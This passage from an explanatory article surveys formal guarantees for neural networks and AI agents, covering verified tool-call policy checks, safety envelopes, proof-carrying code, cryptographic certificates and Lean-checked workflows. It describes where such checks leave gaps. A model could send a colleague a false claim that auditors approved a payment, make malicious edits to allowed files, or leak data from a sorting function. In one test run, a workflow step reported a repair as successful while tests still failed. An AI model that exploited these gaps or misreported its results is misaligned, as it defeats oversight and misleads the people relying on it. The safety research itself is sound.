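For networks that control machines, Ammann sees promise in certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. Suppose a network controls a heater, and x is the difference in degrees between the actual and the desired temperature. We want to prove that x gets close to zero and stays there, starting anywhere from −10 to 10. Following every possible future would be hopeless. But suppose we can show two facts about a single step:

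- If the size of x is between 1 and 10, the next x is at most 0.9 times as large.
- If the size of x is at most 1, it is still at most 1 after the next step.

By induction, the temperature is within one degree of the target after at most 22 steps, since 10 × 0.9²² is about 0.98, and it stays there forever. The certificate in this example is the size of x. For a power grid, it might be a complicated function of thousands of measurements. AI could search for that function, or train a second network to compute it, while a small trusted program checks the result. As with the battery, the proof depends on an accurate model of how the heater affects the room.

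AI can also help draft specifications, which are hard to write even for mathematicians. Tan mentions a project to verify a modern theorem in Lean, where a team of experts needed a month just to state one key intermediate result. An AI that compares drafts, as in the payroll example, could save much of that time.

The most ambitious use of AI proving skill is to find explanations of how a network works. As in the work on tiny transformers, we can score an explanation by the length of the proof built on it and the strength of that proof's guarantee. An AI could propose thousands of explanations and keep the best, just as it proposes invariants for a loop. But this works only if the network has an explanation much shorter than a list of its weights, and nobody knows whether a large language model does.

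### Could AI find new mathematics?

The best reason to think these obstacles are temporary is that AI may become good enough at mathematics to find a way around them. Tan recounts how quickly the field has moved. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs that Lean could check. In 2025 Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal standard, and it has since solved some problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for decades. A system that can do original research might invent much better ways to bound a network's outputs, or a training method that produces networks that are both capable and easy to verify.

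The known hardness results don't rule this out. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but that result describes the worst case, and developers can choose which networks to build. Mathematics has already helped a great deal, since better bounds are a large part of why tools can now settle every check on the ACAS Xu networks.

Such a discovery might resemble a known idea, in which developers restrict every layer of a network so that it never increases the distance between two inputs. If two images are a distance d apart, their outputs are then at most d apart. Changing an image by d therefore changes each score by at most d, so it can't change the answer if the highest score leads by more than 2d. The proof is the same few lines however many layers or undecided neurons the network has.

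A restriction like this limits what a network can learn, and so far networks trained to make their properties provable have made many more mistakes than ordinary ones. But nobody has proved that the trade-off has to be this severe. If AI found a way to give a large language model equally helpful structure during training, with little loss of ability, the algorithmic obstacle would mostly disappear.

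The theorem in the example would still cover only small changes to an image. Extending it to "never helps an attacker" would require a definition of helping an attacker, and success in mathematics is weak evidence that AI can supply one. Erdős stated his problems precisely, so the AI only had to solve them. Specifying good behavior is hard because people don't agree on what counts as good behavior, or can't express it.

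Nor can any prover establish a false claim, so developers would still have to train a model for which the claim is true.

The counterargument is therefore strongest for networks with a few well-understood inputs and a clear task, such as controlling a power grid. Better training methods and better certificates could plausibly bring useful proofs for these networks within a few years. The counterargument is much weaker for a general chatbot, where mathematical progress addresses only one of the obstacles. A proof that a capable language model never reveals a given secret, for any prompt up to some realistic length, would be good evidence that this is changing even for chatbots. The proof would cover far more inputs than anyone could test, although the requirement would still be narrow.

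### The Safeguarded AI program

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had planned to fund research on training networks that are easier to verify. In the original plan for its Safeguarded AI program, David Dalrymple, then the program's director, proposed a "gatekeeper" made of three AI components. The first would help people build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and state the safety requirements. The second would search for proofs that a network acting in that world kept risk below some limit. The third would turn a powerful AI model into "a neural network with high verifiability", for example by removing some of its weights or training a simpler network to imitate it.

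Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate this in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain, and to outperform existing methods there. He also hoped to influence the international race to develop AI. He argued that if scientists agreed that this approach could make powerful AI safe within 15 years and would be profitable along the way, competing developers might find it in their interest to adopt it together.

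ARIA set aside £18 million for a single nonprofit to do the machine-learning work, then canceled that part of the program shortly before applications for the main phase were due. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had already thought they would probably choose none of the applicants. Each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the team would have developed anyway, so the money would do more good if spent on tools for those models to use.

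In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann, who succeeded him, also gives the pace of AI progress as the reason for moving the £18 million to tools. The program now concentrates on making society more resilient, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The difficulty of verifying neural networks isn't one of the stated reasons, and networks that control physical systems remain part of the program. Ammann does acknowledge that proving directly that such a network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable, and recommends certificates instead.

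In May 2026, ARIA called for proposals in cybersecurity, the program's first application, and offered £20 million to teams that would use AI to build and verify software that attackers are likely to target. The suggested targets include proof checkers and the software that serves AI models, where a fault could expose a customer's data or let someone steal the weights. According to its funding page, ARIA now accepts applications on a rolling basis.

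The call does not claim that verified software would prevent wrong configurations, tampering with suppliers, physical side channels or attacks that trick people. It estimates that the remaining attacks cause 30 to 40 percent of the total cost of cyberattacks, so by its estimate even flawless software would leave most of the losses. The call also warns that a specification may be incomplete even for the attacks it is meant to cover, so teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and proving a component, then an independent group with full access to their work spends a week trying to break it. In the final week, the teams study the results and choose their next target.

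## Guarantees on the border between the two

Some recent systems come with proofs that seem to limit what a model does, but most of these systems have no proof about the model's weights. We can find out what such a proof guarantees by asking, as before, whether it would still hold if someone replaced the weights.

### Checks on a model's actions

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails or issuing refunds. The model only writes a request, such as "send this text to this address", and ordinary software carries it out. A company can therefore put a program between the model and that software to refuse any request that a policy forbids.

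Companies can already buy such a check. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that checks every tool request against rules written in Cedar, Amazon's access-control language. Customers can write the rules in ordinary English, and the service translates them into Cedar. AWS promises that enforcement stays reliable "regardless of how the agent is implemented".

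*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a check of this kind, written in Lean and proved correct. Like Cedar, it allows a request only if a rule permits it and none forbids it. It also refuses a request if an applicable requirement isn't met or information is missing. Rules can refer to earlier events, so a policy might allow an exchange only after the customer has confirmed that exact exchange. A model can't get around this by claiming that the customer agreed, because the check uses only trusted records.

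The theorem states that for every policy, request and history, the program allows the request only if the policy does. So if the records are accurate and every request that matters goes through the program, no model can take an action that the policy forbids. The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights. Sankar and colleagues tested five models of very different sizes on simulated customer service. Without the program, the models took at least 33 forbidden actions, and with it they took none.

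With the check, another language model acting as a judge still found breaches of the written company policy in 5.6 percent of the conversations, compared with 9.7 percent without it. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, but the Lean policy also covers only the part of the written policy that software can enforce. A strict policy can also block useful work. In a second experiment, the policy did not allow the models to change any data. The check reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but the models' success rate at legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent.

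*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) points out that judging each request by itself works poorly when the order of actions matters. Suppose a model is allowed to upload a status report but not the company's secret inventory. If it copies the inventory into the report file, the same upload command that was harmless before now leaks the inventory. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) handles this by running each command in a temporary copy of the file system and recording which files it reads and writes. Once the inventory has been copied into the report, the system labels the report as sensitive and blocks the upload.

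They also used a language model to write Lean-checked proofs that seven properties hold for every sequence of actions their policy allows. One property is that secret data never reaches an outside server. In tests with coding agents, the system blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could trace and wrongly stopped 4.7 percent of the harmless runs. The proofs assume that the system correctly works out what each command does. An early version didn't, because it overlooked hard links, which give one file a second name.

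Such a theorem also guarantees less when a language model fills in the verified function's arguments, as in *VeriGuard* (2025). The function decides whether an action is acceptable. If the model wrongly labels an address as a colleague's, the function approves the email even though the proof about the function is correct.

### A misleading email to a colleague

Suppose a policy lets a model email only colleagues. A program can compare the address with a staff list, and a proof can guarantee that no email goes to anyone else. The model can still email a colleague in accounting and falsely claim that the auditors have approved a payment. The policy allows this email because the address is on the list. A rule that emails must be true would forbid it, but the program has no way to check whether an email is true.

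Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a model from making malicious changes to a file it is allowed to edit. In two collections of agent runs, they judged that 28 and 22 percent of the runs needed a person or another language model to examine the content.

A policy can control content indirectly if ordinary code can produce that content. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of a model that must send Alice one email containing the public parts of a private report. The policy requires the text to come from a trusted function that removes the private fields, and the address to come from a particular directory. The model then has little room to mislead anyone. But the first version of the policy accepted anything the function had processed, including text from an attacker, so it needed another rule requiring the function's input to be the report.

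Shivakumar and colleagues also show that giving a model more permission can stop it from doing its job. Suppose the first permission on a list lets a model delete file B once, the second lets it delete file A once, and the program always uses the first permission that fits. Somebody then extends the first permission to cover either file. If the model now deletes A, it uses up that permission and can no longer delete B, although it can delete A again. Shivakumar and colleagues use Lean to check whether a change preserves every sequence of actions that worked before. This check does not establish whether the new policy is safe.

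### A network inside a safety envelope

People can sometimes prove guarantees about the behavior of a neural network that controls a vehicle. VerSAILLE, the method in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024), divides the proof into a part about physics and a part about the network.

Take a car that follows another car moving at constant speed. The gap is p meters, the rear car is closing it at v meters per second, and braking reduces v by B meters per second every second. The rear car needs v²/(2B) meters to stop closing the gap, so we can call a state safe if p is greater than that. Suppose a network chooses the acceleration once every T seconds. It may keep the current speed only if the state will still be safe at the next decision:

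p − vT > v²/(2B).

With v = 10, B = 5 and T = 1, the gap must be more than 20 meters. Braking is always acceptable, and a similar formula covers speeding up. Together these rules form a control envelope, which specifies the acceptable actions in each state. A controller that starts in a safe state and stays within the envelope will be in a safe state at every later decision, so by induction it never hits the car in front. This part of the proof uses only the equations of motion and applies to any controller.

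The second part shows that in every safe state, the network picks an action inside the envelope. This proof considers one pass through the network at a time, so tools for proving facts about trained networks can help. Most of these tools accept only linear conditions, but the envelope contains v². Teuber and colleagues therefore replace curves with straight segments and check each apparent violation against the exact formula. They prove that if a sound verifier finds no safe state in which the network leaves the envelope, the vehicle stays safe for unlimited time.

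If somebody replaced the weights, the physics would still hold, but the check of the network would have to run again and might fail.

The main case study is a set of networks that generate instructions for pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Earlier researchers had worked out an envelope for this problem. Teuber and colleagues assumed that the other aircraft was flying level and covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and times of 6 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. There were eight scenarios, one for each instruction the pilot might already have received.

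The tool proved the networks safe in two of the eight scenarios, where the previous instruction was not to climb or not to descend. Each proof took about 20 minutes. In the other six scenarios, the tool found thousands of unsafe regions. In one example, the network issues an instruction to climb and then reverses it, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The two proofs leave out the "clear of conflict" message. When the researchers let the other aircraft climb or descend, they also found violations in those two scenarios.

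Even so, the two proofs establish more than those about the ACAS Xu networks, which covered one answer at a time. These two cover all later moments and rule out near-collisions themselves. They were possible because the network has only a few inputs and 270 neurons, and because equations describe its environment well. At the time, other work on properties this broad had handled networks of up to about 100 neurons.

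Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to more case studies is a shortage of safe networks. They also trained a network to steer an airship. Its very good average performance in tests hid the fact that it was provably unsafe over large parts of its range, where certain unlikely winds could make it fail.

Engineers could instead check the envelope while the vehicle is moving and override any action outside it. Because this method checks actions, it works for any weights, and it would make even the six failing aircraft scenarios safe, provided that a safe action is always available. A proof in advance has the advantage of needing no override, since a pilot would probably lose trust in a system whose advice kept changing because a second program overrode the first.

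### Outputs that come with a proof

When a model writes code, it can also write a proof that the code meets a specification, which the recipient can verify with a proof checker. The theorem is about the delivered code, so its truth doesn't depend on the model. Replacing the model's weights changes only how often it produces code and a proof that the checker accepts. That rate varies greatly between models and programming languages.

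Sankar and colleagues applied the same idea to tool requests, using a search program instead of a model. When the policy rejects a request, the program looks for a similar one and proves that the policy allows it. For example, if 60 units of a 100-unit budget have been spent and a model asks to spend 70 more, the program can propose 40, as long as the task permits a smaller amount. The program found an acceptable alternative for 88 of 252 rejected requests that contained a wrong value.

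The specification may still leave something out. For example, a malicious model could write a sorting function that returns the right list but also sends it to a stranger. Some languages prevent an ordinary function from using the network, but in others the specification has to forbid it.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to go further and replace the network itself with verified code. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues tested whether software could automatically extract a program from a trained network. They trained small networks on 62 simple algorithmic tasks. Each network reads its input one item at a time and stores its memory as a list of numbers.

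Suppose a neural network adds two binary numbers from right to left. It only needs to remember whether to carry a 1. Its memory may hold many numbers, but if it has learned the task well, the memory's states will fall into two clusters, one for "carry" and one for "no carry". Software can find the clusters, tabulate how each input moves the network from one to the other, and look for a short formula that fits the table. The result is a few lines of ordinary code, which someone can prove correct by induction on the length of the numbers. The proof compares the code with the specification for addition, so it holds even if the code doesn't match the network exactly.

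The method produced correct programs for 32 of the 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 couldn't solve. This is a success for the idea, but people already knew short programs for tasks like addition, and nobody knows one for recognizing a stop sign or judging whether a letter will offend its reader. Software might still extract a program from a network that can do these things, but the program could be as long and as hard to explain as the network's weights. There would also be no specification to prove it correct against.

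Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would be far more convincing if somebody extracted a program for a skill that no programmer knows how to write.

### Proof that a particular model produced an answer

A customer who pays for a large model can't easily tell whether the server used a cheaper one. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with cryptographic proofs. Typically in such schemes, the provider publishes a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. With each answer, the server sends a proof that the model with that fingerprint computed the answer from the customer's prompt. The proof need not reveal the weights.

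This is practical because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a server multiplies two tables A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and claims that the product is C. The usual method takes a billion multiplications. To check the claim, we can pick a random list r of 1,000 numbers and test whether

A(Br) = Cr,

which takes three million. If C is wrong and we choose the numbers in r from a large enough range, the two sides will almost certainly differ. DeepProve uses more elaborate methods that also rely on random checks, and it covers every operation in the model.

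Unlike the proofs that Lean checks, each of these certificates covers a single run of the model and leaves a tiny chance that a cheating server goes undetected.

Producing certificates is still slow. Gailly and colleagues report certifying 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Gemma 3, a more recent one. A certificate for a 500-token answer from Gemma 3 therefore takes almost six minutes to produce, although the customer can check it in a few seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute. Certification would presumably be much slower for the largest current models.

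The theorem that false certificates almost never pass holds for any weights, but each certificate is tied to one set of weights. If the server replaced the weights, its certificates would no longer match the published fingerprint. This answers one of Dickson's objections, that a customer who receives a proof about a chatbot can't tell whether it applies to the chatbot they are using. If someone had proved a guarantee about a network's behavior, a certificate could show that this same network produced the answer.

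The certificate alone is not evidence that the answer is good. If the company with two models had published the fingerprint of the sabotaging one, the server would send the password function that checks only eight characters, along with a valid certificate.

### Workflows that assume the model does its job

Companies often divide a large task into steps and write separate instructions for the model at each step. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) uses Lean to check such a workflow before it runs. Each step has a precondition describing what it needs and a postcondition describing what it should produce.

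One example workflow answers questions about a scientific paper. One step collects pieces of evidence, each with a text and a source. The next step requires page numbers and a summary, which no earlier step produces, so Lean reports an error. When a workflow passes, Lean has proved that the information available at the start and the postconditions of earlier steps provide everything each step needs.

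The proof assumes that a model can produce the required result if it gets what it needs. Wang and colleagues call this assumption LLMExec and enter it in Lean as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. If a step's postcondition is that a bug is fixed, the axiom assumes that the model can fix it. In one of their test runs, a step that was supposed to confirm a repair treated it as successful while tests were still failing.

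The axiom as printed also has a logical problem. It covers every step that anyone could define, including one with an impossible postcondition, such as producing a number both above and below 5. The axiom then implies that this number exists, and Lean can prove anything from a contradiction. This probably didn't affect the experiments, which compare the conditions of realistic workflows. Stating the assumption separately for each step of the workflow would be safer, so that one impossible step couldn't undermine every other proof.

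The check does help people find badly designed workflows. On 50 hard programming problems, workflows that passed it solved 58 percent on average, compared with 43 percent for those that failed. In one failing workflow, later steps had no access to the results of earlier ones. After the researchers corrected this, its success rate with GPT-5.2 rose from 52 to 62 percent.

But workflows that passed still failed on about 42 percent of the problems. Either a model didn't meet a postcondition, or meeting all the postconditions wasn't enough to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues can also check the conditions after a run. Of the 1,460 conditions in the workflows they tested, 158 were too vague for a program to evaluate, so another language model had to judge them.

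The proof relies on the axiom that the model does not produce nonsense, and all the useful facts about the weights are in that axiom. If somebody replaced the weights with random numbers, the model would produce nonsense at every step, but the theorem would still follow from the axiom.

| Arrangement | What the proof establishes | Does it depend on the weights? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
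| Check on actions | Every action that goes through satisfies the policy | No | Whether the content of an allowed action is honest or harmful, and whether the policy is right |
| Network inside an envelope | The vehicle stays safe for unlimited time | Yes, new weights need a new check | Whether the equations fit the real vehicle, and whether rounding changes the network's choices |
| Output with a proof | The delivered program meets its specification | No, they affect only how often the model succeeds | Whether the specification is right, and every task that has none |
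| Cryptographic certificate | The stated model produced this answer | The method works for any weights, but each certificate is tied to one set | Whether the answer is any good |
| Workflow model | Each step gets what it needs if the earlier steps do their job | No, because the proof assumes that the model does its job | Whether the model does its job |
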